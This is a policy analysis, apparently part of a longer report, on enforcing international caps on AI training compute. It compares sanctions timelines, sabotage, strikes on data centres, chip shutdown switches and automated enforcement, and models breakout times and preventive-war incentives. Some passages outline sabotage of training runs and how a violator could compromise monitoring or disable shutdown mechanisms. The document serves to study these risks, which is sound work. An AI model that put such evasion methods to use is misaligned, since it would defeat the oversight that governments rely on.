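Governments have imposed sanctions within days in some cases and after more than a year in others. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq four days later. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 24 September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed 15 months later.

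| Step | Iraq, counting from the invasion | Iran, counting from the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council makes a binding demand | Same day | 10 months (31 July 2006) |
| First UN sanctions | 4 days (6 August 1990) | 15 months (23 December 2006) |
| Oil embargo | 4 days, by the UN | More than 6 years, by the EU (agreed on 23 January 2012) |
| Security Council authorises force | Almost 4 months (29 November 1990) | Never |
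| Attack | Five and a half months (17 January 1991) | Almost 20 years (13 June 2025) |

The first UN sanctions against Iran were also narrower than those against Iraq. They covered nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of ten organisations and twelve people. The sanctions against Iraq cut off its whole economy, with exceptions mainly for medicine and some food.

Nobody could dispute that Iraq had invaded Kuwait, because its army was occupying the capital. The Cold War was ending, and the Soviet Union, Iraq's main arms supplier until then, joined the United States in condemning the invasion the day after it began. Other governments also feared that Iraq might attack Saudi Arabia next, and they needed Saudi oil. They accepted the high cost of acting, as the price of oil roughly doubled by October.

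Iran's violation consisted of undeclared nuclear work and incomplete reports, and governments disagreed about what it meant. Russia and China abstained when the IAEA's board voted in 2005, and the board did not send the case to the Security Council until February 2006. Britain, France and Germany were still hoping to negotiate. Iran also sold oil that its customers did not want to lose. When EU governments agreed on an oil embargo in January 2012, they let existing contracts run until July so that importers could find other suppliers.

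Neither set of sanctions brought a quick change in behaviour. In December 1990 CIA director William Webster told Congress that the embargo had shut off more than 90% of Iraq's imports and 97% of its exports. Iraq stayed in Kuwait until a military campaign drove it out. The coalition had spent much of the five and a half months before the attack moving hundreds of thousands of troops to the Gulf.

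Iran kept adding centrifuges while sanctions slowly tightened. It accepted limits in the interim agreement of November 2013, almost 17 months after the EU embargo took full effect. By then its oil exports had fallen by about half, and American sanctions had cut its banks off from much of the world. Iranians had also elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek sanctions relief. The pressure probably helped, but even the strongest measures took well over a year. The UN sanctions that snapback restored in 2025 did not bring the inspectors back.

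If a government expelled inspectors and restarted its data centres, the violation would be as obvious as Iraq's. But the United States and China, unlike Iraq, can veto Security Council resolutions, so other countries would have to organise sanctions against either of them outside the UN, and would be giving up a far more important trading partner. Even if they managed a near-total embargo within four days, a state with 100,000 H100s would finish a 10^26 FLOP run 25 days after the embargo began. It could finish almost six such runs in the time that Iraq held out before the bombing began.

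## Strikes, sabotage and shutdown switches

Most sanctions leave a violator's existing chips running. Sabotage, military strikes and remote shutdown can stop those chips, in some cases within minutes, but only if governments have prepared well in advance. Most of these measures also carry some risk of war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a state that built superintelligence alone could dominate the others or lose control of the system, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and each state would hold back because it expected this. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power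 attacks because the other would destroy it in return. MAIM needs no treaty, but states could use the same threat of sabotage to enforce a compute cap.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expected a rival to escalate in steps, beginning with espionage to learn what the project was doing. The rival could then turn to covert sabotage, with insiders tampering with a model's weights or hackers spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants. Bombing the data centres would come later, though the three authors thought it would probably be unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

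They presented MAIM both as a forecast and as the safest realistic way to develop superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, and gives a personal probability for each:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
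| If so, China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If they do, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more.

An essay by the political scientist James Fearon in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the claim about China's expectations. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably find and destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal, so a state with such AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to bomb a rival's data centres. But Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they expect, whether or not they are right.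 Fearon's argument would also do little to reassure anyone whose main fear is that the AI will escape its owner's control.

### Objections and replies

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that makes nuclear deterrence work. AI improves gradually, so the leading country could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

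Delaney collects two replies from the debate. The first is that vague threats can still deter. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country will shoot it down, but Russia is more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired. The second is that a state can show its limits by escalating slowly, using a small cyberattack as a warning before doing anything worse.

A compute cap would answer part of Wildeford's objection by setting a numerical limit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses an earlier proposal by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, to enforce a moratorium on frontier AI, by air strike if necessary. According to MIRI, such a proposal assumes that outsiders can detect some level of progress, that they can stop a project there, and that stopping it there prevents AI from becoming smarter than people. A limit of 10^24 FLOP probably meets the last condition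 for now. Governments might still doubt that a training run slightly over the limit justified an air strike.

Another objection is that a state could protect its chips by putting them underground or by spreading one training run across many sites. Delaney replies that AI chips are now concentrated in a few places, and that moving or hardening them would take the leader time and money while its rival caught up. A rival could also plant hidden malicious code in a training run, or just claim to have done so, which might make the leader afraid to use its own model for military purposes. These replies are reasonable for an open violation by a state with large data centres, but they help very little against a covert project, because a rival cannot strike a site it has not found.

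A copy of the model could also survive a strike. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. The researchers would still know their methods, as Iran's nuclear engineers did after the strikes of June 2025. Supporters of MAIM can answer that a model needs chips to run and many more to improve, so an attack would still delay the project.

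Retaliation is probably the most serious problem. Nuclear powers have avoided major wars with one another. Delaney notes that an attack on AI infrastructure might look more aggressive than its planners intended, because the same infrastructure supports the economy and the armed forces. Defenders of MAIM reply that an attacker would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. They think the American public would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. China could make it easier for Washington to back down by limiting its own AI too. But American leaders might see backing down as weakness, and an attacker would have to act without knowing how they would react.

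*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival. On this view, governments should try to make those threats less dangerous, for example by explaining their planned steps beforehand and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

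Some ways of keeping MAIM stable would be hard for any government to accept. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch AI projects and interfere with them without using missiles. Criminals and other countries could exploit the same weaknesses to steal the models. A government that took the threat of attack seriously would also be tempted to harden and hide its facilities, which Mueller lists among the standard ways to avert an attack.

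### How much time an attack would buy

In 2026 a researcher built a simulation to estimate whether the United States and China could deny each other superintelligence by destroying computing power. The simulation combines a forecast of each country's chips with the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country reaches superintelligence.

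| Attack | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing computing power once | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the old |
| Destroy the main chip factories instead | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Do both | About the same peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Do both, then keep destroying 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delay |

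In the simulation, no attack launched in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The general estimate is a delay of one to five years, which the defender could shorten. A simulated government that gave 90% of its surviving computing power to its leading company nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. When the attacker hit only the factories, this response could leave the company with more computing power for research than it would have had in peacetime.

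An early attack does the most damage because the defender hasn't yet installed the chips it needs, but at that point there is little evidence that the defender's AI will become dangerous. The attacker would also have to hit several dozen sites. This would be harder for China than for the United States, because China would have more sites to destroy and has less ability to strike at long range. Attacking the chip factories in Taiwan would also damage China's own chip supply.

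The simulation assumes that the defender keeps buying chips as fast as it had planned, which a tight cap would make difficult. The violator with 100,000 H100s would normally finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If a strike at the start destroyed 90% of the chips and another 10,000 arrived each month, the run would take about three and a half months. If deliveries also stopped, it would take nine and a half. Stopping deliveries without a strike would delay the run by only a day, so a chip cutoff is much more useful combined with a strike than used instead of one.

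These gains shrink if the strike comes late. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so a violator hit on day 15 could resume from the latest copy. With a tenth of its chips and no deliveries, it would finish the other half of the run in under five months. At the recent estimate of a sixfold improvement each year, better software would also make up for a tenfold loss of chips in about 15 months, though research would probably slow with so few chips for experiments.

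### Preparation and escalation

The best-known example of sabotage by computer code is Stuxnet, a program that damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. The United States and Israel probably made it, and it probably took them several years. Iran replaced the broken machines within about a year and continued enriching uranium. Tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 suggest that AI is making it faster and cheaper to break into well-protected networks. This should shorten the time needed to prepare sabotage, unless defenders use the same AI to fix the vulnerabilities first.

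Physical attacks need preparation too. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) urges the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AI with human-level abilities. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons and judge the risk of a general war, which could take months if they began only after a violation.

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These attacks are weak evidence about escalation because Iran was already fighting the United States. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value strategic targets.

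Nobody has tried most of these measures against an AI project. The estimates below are rough guesses from the historical cases, the simulation and the training-time arithmetic:

| Measure | Preparation | Delay to an open violator | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tampering with code or training data | Months to years | Weeks to months, while engineers find the fault and repeat the work | Low until the victim identifies the attacker |
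| Cyberattack on power or cooling | Months to years | Days to months | Moderate |
| Sabotage of cables or transformers | Weeks to months | Days for cables, perhaps more than a year for large transformers | Moderate to high |
| Strikes on data centres | Days if forces and plans are ready, otherwise months | 2–3 months for a one-month run, or 8–9 if deliveries stop too | Very high against a nuclear power |
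| Strikes on data centres and chip factories | The same | About 1–3 years, perhaps more if early | Very high, with severe damage to other economies |
| Shutdown switches in the chips | At least 1–2 years, before any violation | As long as the switches hold | Lower, because nobody dies and governments can undo it |

Mueller observes that a state cannot easily deter attacks it cannot trace, which makes covert sabotage tempting. But sabotage may be riskier than it looks, because the victim might blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary equipment failure for an attack.

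### Syria's reactor, 2007

Even a government with strong evidence, aircraft within range and a much weaker opponent may take months to attack. In March 2007 Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert, which showed a nearly complete reactor of a North Korean type suited to making plutonium. In April Israel showed its evidence to the White House, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb the site. Bush declined in July, preferring diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September in a raid that took a few hours, about six months after Israel obtained the photographs.

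American analysts were confident that the building in Syria was a reactor but had low confidence that the country had a nuclear weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a warhead. Bush cited this when he explained why he had refused to bomb the reactor. A government that caught a rival breaking a compute cap might likewise know exactly what the chips were doing but not whether the resulting model would be dangerous.

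Israel could wait because an unfinished reactor makes no plutonium. Its deadline was the reactor's start-up, since bombing a reactor in operation could have spread radioactive material. Work in a data centre advances every day that states deliberate, and outsiders have no comparably visible sign that time is running out. Retaliation was also less of a worry in 2007. Syria had no nuclear weapons, and Israel's silence about the raid for more than ten years made it easier for President Assad to deny that there had been a reactor and do nothing. If an attacker destroyed several dozen data centres, Washington or Beijing could not use a similar denial to avoid retaliating.

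### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Plan A would make data centres easy to destroy from the start, so that such a raid would not be needed. The AI Futures Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), and Hendrycks regards it as a version of MAIM. It is meant to make the growth in chips under the deal reversible. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy what the other had added, and any race would resume with roughly the computing power that existed before the deal.

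Part of the threat comes from where the data centres are. The United States would build its new ones in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Either side could then bomb the other's chips without attacking the other's homeland and, if the staff had time to leave, without killing anyone.

The chips provide the other part. Each would need a regular encrypted "continue" message from the rival government. A chip would check that the message was genuine, run until the message expired, and then stop unless a new one had arrived. China could therefore shut down American data centres just by not sending new messages.

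If each permission lasted a day, 100,000 H100s could complete up to three runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP after the rival stopped sending permissions. A fleet of 18 million, roughly China's share of the chips in Plan A's 2029, could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under four hours. Permissions would therefore have to last an hour or less, but a two-hour network failure could then switch off a whole country's AI.

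### Detecting, destroying and choosing

In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson accepts the logic of MACD but doubts that it would work quickly enough. By the 2030s there would be so many chips that an intelligence explosion might last only days, and it could be over before it was detected. Even if it were only half finished by then, the violator could copy its models and methods elsewhere just before losing its data centres, and would begin the race to rebuild with a large lead.

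Davidson expects a violator to prepare for this. It would first compromise the monitoring equipment, then start the explosion in secret and continually copy its results elsewhere. It might use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes building every AI system to refuse to help with such a search, but concedes that inspectors need AI to look for the same weaknesses in order to fix them.

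Destroying the chips could also take too long. A violator might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's military from the region where its own data centres are. That would delay the troops, but the owner would have to trust the host country to protect extremely valuable property.

The arrangement is harder with more countries. If Europe caught up with the United States and China, it would presumably have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's chips and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. But China and Europe might agree to start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States could not stop them.

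Davidson worries most that if one government broke the deal, the other would choose not to respond. Suppose the United States broke it. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. If China did nothing, both countries would keep their chips and race. Fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking under nuclear deterrence, but under MACD it would discourage China from punishing the violation.

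China would also come out of the exchange weaker relative to the United States. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in "cold storage", out of the rival's reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. In 2040, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States before the exchange, and a tenth as much after both sides had carried out their threats. By then, the United States might already have copied China's new models.

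Destroying only the data centres would not be enough, because a violator could soon replace them if it kept its chip factories, and could rebuild the factories if it kept its robots. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, in zones that the rival can destroy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against a decision to destroy most of the economy. Presidents would also change over the years, and public support for the pause might fade.

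This is a strong objection to relying on total destruction, but a weaker objection to relying on the "continue" messages. China could withhold them for three days while inspectors investigated. If the United States did the same, each country would lose about 0.8% of a year's computing, and both could resume afterwards. A government would find this pause much easier to order than an attack on most of the world's factories and robots. The pause would fail if the violator had disabled the switches, but chips that kept running without permission would be unusually clear evidence of cheating.

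### Technical and political speed

Engineers can already make the mechanical part of a shutdown fast. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, 100,000 H100s would complete about 0.0014% of a run of 10^26 FLOP. If governments took a week to agree on the order, the same chips would complete almost a quarter of the run.

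OpenAI's system also works only if OpenAI wants to stop. The company owns the switch, gives the order and employs the people who carry it out. Under a treaty, the order would come from a rival government after an alarm, an investigation and probably a dispute, and the violator would be trying to block it. Cutting the shutdown from 35 seconds to one would make no practical difference to the total time, which would depend almost entirely on whether the decision took six months or a day.

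### Automating the decision

Davidson therefore suggests handing the decision to AI as the stock of chips grows. Highly reliable AI systems would watch for violations and bomb the data centres if they found one, without human approval. If this worked, leaders could not hesitate or give in to lobbying, and a state thinking of cheating would know that.

The most obvious danger is a false alarm. If the system watches 100 sites and each day has a one-in-a-million chance of mistakenly ordering an attack on any given site, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years is about 30%. During the false missile warning of 1983, the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was a malfunction and reported it as one. An automatic system would have no officer to make that judgment. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if its leaders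 were dead, but by most accounts it still left the final launch to officers in a bunker.

An AI with this authority would also have to be more trustworthy than any the treaty's members knew how to build, since they would have signed largely because they could not yet make powerful AI safe. A hacker who gained control of it could destroy a large part of the world economy, and a violator who corrupted its sensors could cheat without being punished. Automatic bombing would also conflict with Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of major military decisions.

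These objections are much weaker if governments automate only a temporary shutdown. Monitors could let a site's permission lapse as soon as an alarm sounded, and officials from both countries could restore it once inspectors had explained the alarm. A false alarm would cause only a short interruption. But a violator that had disabled its switches would keep computing, and leaders would still have to decide whether to bomb the site.

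## Resuming one's own training and the pressure to act first

A government can also respond to a violation by leaving the cap and resuming its own training, which requires neither a coalition nor an attack. Resuming can stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, but it does not protect against AI that escapes human control. If that is the main danger, a second country training in a hurry makes it worse.

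### When the responder catches up

The responder starts late, so it can finish first only if it trains faster:

time lost before resuming + own training time < violator's training time

Suppose that the responder takes 90 days to detect the violation, confirm it and decide to leave the cap, and 60 more to get its teams and data centres ready. The violator has 100,000 H100s and needs 10^27 FLOP, which takes it 290 days. A responder with 400,000 H100s could do the same run in 72:

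90 + 60 + 72 = 222 days, so the responder finishes 68 days ahead

If the dangerous model needs only 10^26 FLOP, the violator finishes in 29 days and the responder's extra chips hardly matter:

90 + 60 + 7 = 157 days, so the responder finishes 128 days behind

Other changes to the first example also make the responder lose:

| Change | Violator finishes | Responder finishes |
|---|---|---|
| The responder has only 100,000 H100s | Day 290 | Day 440 |
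| The violator has the 400,000 and the responder 100,000 | Day 72 | Day 440 |
| The violator's methods need half as many operations | Day 145 | Day 222 |

Even with unlimited chips, a responder could not overtake a run that took less than the 150 days the responder had lost. But if the violator then needed a year to turn its model into weapons or factories, a responder that finished 77 days later would probably still be in time. If an intelligence explosion lasted only two weeks, the 60 days of preparation alone would be far too long.

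Restarting is quickest if the chips are still in use and the researchers are still working. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company slows down by moving chips from research to serving customers, which raises customers' share of its computing power from 19% to 51%. It could reverse this within days if it was willing to turn customers away. Restarting could take longer under MIRI's draft treaty, because a research ban might have scattered the researchers years earlier and a member must give 12 months' notice before leaving. If the responder in the first example gave full notice and prepared in the meantime, it would finish on day 527, almost eight months after the violator. General treaty law lets a state suspend its obligations when another commits a serious breach, but the accused state would deny the breach.

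If governments had dismantled the chip industry, a state responding to a violation would be slow to resume training, but so would any violator without hidden chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement puts the delay at 10 to 20 years and hopes that governments would use that time to revive the deal.

The threat of resuming training can also deter a violation, since a state that expects to be overtaken gains little by cheating. The United States can make this threat more convincingly than China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

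### Racing instead of enforcing

In Forethought's critique, Davidson warned that a wronged government under Plan A may prefer racing over enforcement, because enforcement would mean losing its own data centres and immediately hurting its citizens and companies.

The United States and China would be in very different positions after a collapse. Davidson gives these shares of the world's computing power, counting as stored chips the pre-deal amounts that each country may keep out of its rival's reach:

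| | United States | China | Other countries | China's time for a run that takes the US 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in 2040, if nobody enforces | 35% | 20% | 45% | 175 days |
| Stored chips, if both sides' data centres are destroyed | 80% | 8% | 12% | 1,000 days |

If the United States broke the deal and China chose to race, China would probably lose, unless other countries lent it some of their 45%. Enforcing the deal would leave China even further behind, so a Chinese government that cared only about winning the race would never enforce it.

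If China were the violator, enforcement would raise the American advantage from 1.75:1 to 10:1. Washington would have a competitive reason to enforce, and perhaps to accuse China on weak evidence. Other countries' share would fall by almost three-quarters because of a dispute between the United States and China.

All of these states would lose nearly all their computing power. By Davidson's growth estimates, the world would have about 10,000 times as much computing power in 2040 as in 2030. If the stored chips equaled the 2030 stock, the United States would keep about 1/4,400 of its 2040 computing power and China about 1/25,000. The reason to enforce the caps is that any race afterward would be much slower.

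The choice therefore depends on how much a government fears the race itself. Suppose that Chinese leaders value a race that ends safely at 80 points, even though they might lose it, and value the destruction of both sides' data centres at 60. They value a race that ends in loss of control at zero. If p is the chance of losing control, they should enforce when:

60 > 80 × (1 − p), which means p > 25%

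Leaders would race if they put the risk at 10% and enforce if they put it at 50%. Plan A works only if both governments' estimates stay above some such threshold for a decade or more. A government close to the threshold might deliberate for several days, which could be too long. Root (2026) reaches a compatible result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using game theory to find that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

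Friedman notes that Plan A itself gives the deal a roughly 48% chance of failing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

### Whether a cap uses up the leader's advantage

One reader of Plan A objected that the United States would have used up its entire lead by the end of the pause, because a covert project would have had more than a decade to catch up. One author disagreed. By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and better verification have made governments very confident that no covert project exists, and the author thinks inspectors would very likely have found one of that size anyway.

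This answer does not cover rivals who catch up legally. Another reader imagined a pause at the level of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. China would presumably build an equivalent, and nobody could gain a new lead because all research would be public. If the deal then collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence, where previously perhaps only Anthropic could.

Plan A accepts this loss deliberately. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies to reach the frontier, partly because it fears what a single winner might do with its power. It also expects the winner of an unrestricted race to have only a small lead and to be unwilling to slow down for safety. That gives people who mainly fear losing control of AI a good reason to give up the lead, since they would gain little from one that nobody used to make AI safer. The argument is less persuasive to people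 who mainly fear Chinese dominance.

Davidson has both fears. Plan A would bring China close to the United States in computing power and level with it in algorithms, so China would be in a much stronger position if the deal broke down and nobody enforced it. Enforcement would restore the American advantage in chips, but China would still have the algorithms, its industrial strength and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator. But he calls the objection "far from decisive", because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases this one. He would like a version that does more to preserve the current balance.

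How much of its lead the leader keeps depends on what the cap limits. A cap on capability lets followers keep improving until they reach it. MIRI's limit on training runs preserves more of the lead, because the leader may keep using its existing models while nobody else may train new ones as large. Followers would therefore have less to gain by signing.

### How a closing window can lead to war

In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be in a worse position later. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the most relevant path from an AI race to war. He distinguishes it from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it expects the other side to attack first. Pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

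*War as a Commitment Problem* traces both kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. Suppose two countries are competing for something worth 100 points. By fighting now, the responder would win 70 and lose 15, leaving 55. Once its rival has a far better AI, the responder can expect only 20. It does better by fighting now unless its rival can give it something worth at least 35 that the rival cannot take back.

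The responder may be unsure that the rival's training will succeed. If there is a chance q that it does, and the responder keeps its 70 points otherwise, it should fight when:

55 > 20q + 70 × (1 − q), which means q > 30%

*Preventive war and sovereign debt*, which adds lending to a standard model of bargaining and war, finds that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. Superintelligence could be such a shift, because any one training run may fail to produce it but success might be decisive.

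These calculations assume that the responder must fight now or never, but a long warning time can give it the option to wait. Suppose an alarm has a 30% chance of being false, and inspectors could settle the question in a month. If a strike has an 80% chance of working today and a 70% chance next month, waiting is sensible, because it lowers the chance of success only slightly and avoids a substantial risk of attacking an innocent country. If the suspected violator is moving its chips into tunnels, and a strike next month would have only a 20% chance of working, leaders will feel strong pressure to strike at once. They could face this pressure even if the violator needed another year to finish training.

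### Conditions for a calm crisis

The pressure to act first also depends on whether rivals can see what a state is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. In their model, peace prevails if rivals can see the investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to reveal its new power only once it is too late for rivals to prevent it. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence of an investment.

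Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* adds that the investment must take time to pay off, since rivals need a chance to act before it does. It illustrates the effect of uncertainty with Iran, which said its nuclear programme was peaceful but would have said so whether or not this was true.

Violations of a compute cap are often either hidden from rivals or too fast for them to respond to. An open violation is easy to see, but a state with a large stock of chips may succeed within weeks. A hidden project may need ten years, but its rivals cannot see it, so they may attack on suspicion despite the long breakout time. A tight cap on chips with good inspections comes closest to giving rivals both a clear view and time to respond, because a violator would have to build up its stock slowly and in the open.

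Even then, the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model depends on a believable threat of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects such threats between great powers and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. A responder with many more chips might be able to threaten to resume training rather than to bomb, but China could not do this against the United States.

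A longer warning period could be more dangerous if governments spent it unsure how far their rivals had got. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection as Mueller that a long period of such uncertainty is the greatest danger, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the problem, because it makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. A cap with good inspections could give governments both time and a clear view of each other's progress, but if the inspections were poor, it would only prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

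Past cases give some support to both views of warning time. Israel spent about six months consulting Washington over Syria's reactor, then bombed it before it could start up. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of what Mueller calls strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel similarly. But Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week between 2019 and 2022, and nobody bombed its enrichment plants until 2025. Governments probably expected another chance to act before Iran could finish a weapon.

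*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that statistical evidence is harder to get because researchers would need to know what leaders expected. Expectations could also make leaders more patient. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. If Chinese leaders believed in that strategy, they would not see an American lead as a sign that their chance to act was running out.

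### When the violator fears being overtaken

A responder that resumes training can put the original violator under the same pressure. In the first catch-up example, the responder starts its run on day 150 with four times as many chips. The violator can calculate that it will lose by 68 days, and it has 72 days in which attacking the responder's data centres might save its lead.

The responder could reduce this pressure by aiming to finish on the same day as the violator, which would take about 207,000 of its 400,000 H100s. It could also offer to stop if the violator stopped and readmitted inspectors. *Hedging for Better Bets* offers some theoretical support for this limited response. In its model, mild containment makes a rising state's cooperation more believable, because a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. The declining state then has less reason to start a war, even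 when it expects a large shift in power. This works when the two sides are unsure whether their interests conflict. If the responder already knew that the violator wanted to dominate it, it would learn nothing new from an offer to stop, and preventive war remains possible in the model.

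## Setting a cap that leaves time to respond

Governments could choose a response first and then work out which cap would leave time for it. They would add up the delays, then multiply by a safety factor because any of the estimates may be wrong:

required breakout time = (detection + confirmation + decision + response) × safety factor

A government that plans to rely on air strikes and keeps forces ready to attack within a week would need about four and a quarter months to respond if detection and confirmation take a month each and the decision takes two. A safety factor of two raises this to eight and a half months. At the chip speed used so far, 95,000 H100s would take a month to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the training-time formula limits a country's stock to 95,000 ÷ 8.5, or about 11,000 H100s.

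Other responses lead to very different limits. Every time below is an assumption, loosely based on the historical cases:

| Response the government relies on | Delays before it starts | Response time | Breakout time needed | Most H100s a country may hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause, with questions afterwards | 1 day | 1 day | 4 days | 720,000 |
| Strike with forces ready | 4 months | 1 week | 8.5 months | 11,000 |
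| Strike prepared from scratch | 4 months | 6 months | 20 months | 4,800 |
| Sanctions | 4 months | 17 months | 42 months | 2,300 |

Epoch AI estimates that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so all four limits would require deep cuts. The limits would be ten times higher if the dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute it would need, and the four published bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list have thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

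### Three violations

The next table applies the calculation to three kinds of violation. An asterisk marks an assumption. The open violator and the state that commits small breaches both need 10^26 FLOP*. The hidden project has 0.25% of the world's computing power*. It must make its methods 200 times as efficient*, with efficiency tripling each year*, and then do one more year of work*.

| | Open violation | Hidden project | Small, disputed breaches |
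|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100,000* | 500,000* | 8,000*, plus 1,000 a month* for 18 months* |
| **Breakout time** | **29 days** | **70 months** | **22 months** |
| Detection | 1 day* | 36 months* | 1 month* |
| Confirmation | 2 days* | 3 months* | 2 months* |
| Decision | 14 days* | 6 months* | 15 months* |
| **Usable warning** | **12 days** | **25 months** | **4 months** |
| Agreed shutdown (1 day*) | Fits, if the switches still work | Impossible, because hidden chips have no switches | Fits |
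| Strike with forces ready (7 days*) | Fits | Fits, if the site is known | Fits |
| Strike prepared from scratch (6 months*) | Too late | Fits | Too late |
| Resuming one's own training | Too late (67 days*) | Fits (14 months*) | Too late (14 months*) |
| Sanctions (17 months*) | Too late | Fits | Too late |
| Stopping chip deliveries | Too late | No effect, because it has its chips | Too late by then |
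| Breakout time needed for a ready strike, with a safety factor of 2* | 48 days | 90 months | 36 months |

A strike prepared in advance fits within the breakout time in all three columns, but only if every estimate is right. With a safety factor of two, none of the three breakout times is long enough. To leave that margin, the cap would have to limit the open violator to about 60,000 H100s instead of 100,000. Two weeks is also a short time to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power, and a strike would only delay the violator.

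In the third column, the state starts its forbidden run on the day the other governments agree to act. By then it has 26,000 H100s and needs less than four months to finish the run. If a penalty agreed in advance had stopped deliveries as soon as inspectors confirmed the first breach, the state would have had 11,000 H100s and needed almost nine months.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time has these effects on usable warning:

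| Change | Open violation | Hidden project | Small breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 days | 25 months | 4 months |
| Half as many chips | 41 days | 32 months | 7 months |
| Detection takes half as long | 12.5 days | 43 months | 4 months |
| Confirmation takes half as long | 13 days | 26 months | 5 months |
| The decision takes half as long | 19 days | 28 months | 11 months |
| A new method halves the operations needed | None | 17 months | 2 months |

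In an open violation, the number of chips matters most, and when the breaches are small, the speed of the decision does. Against a hidden project, faster detection helps more than any other change in the table, but the pace of software progress matters even more. If methods improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the 25 months would shrink to two and a half months. If a research ban halved the threefold pace, they would grow to almost seven years.

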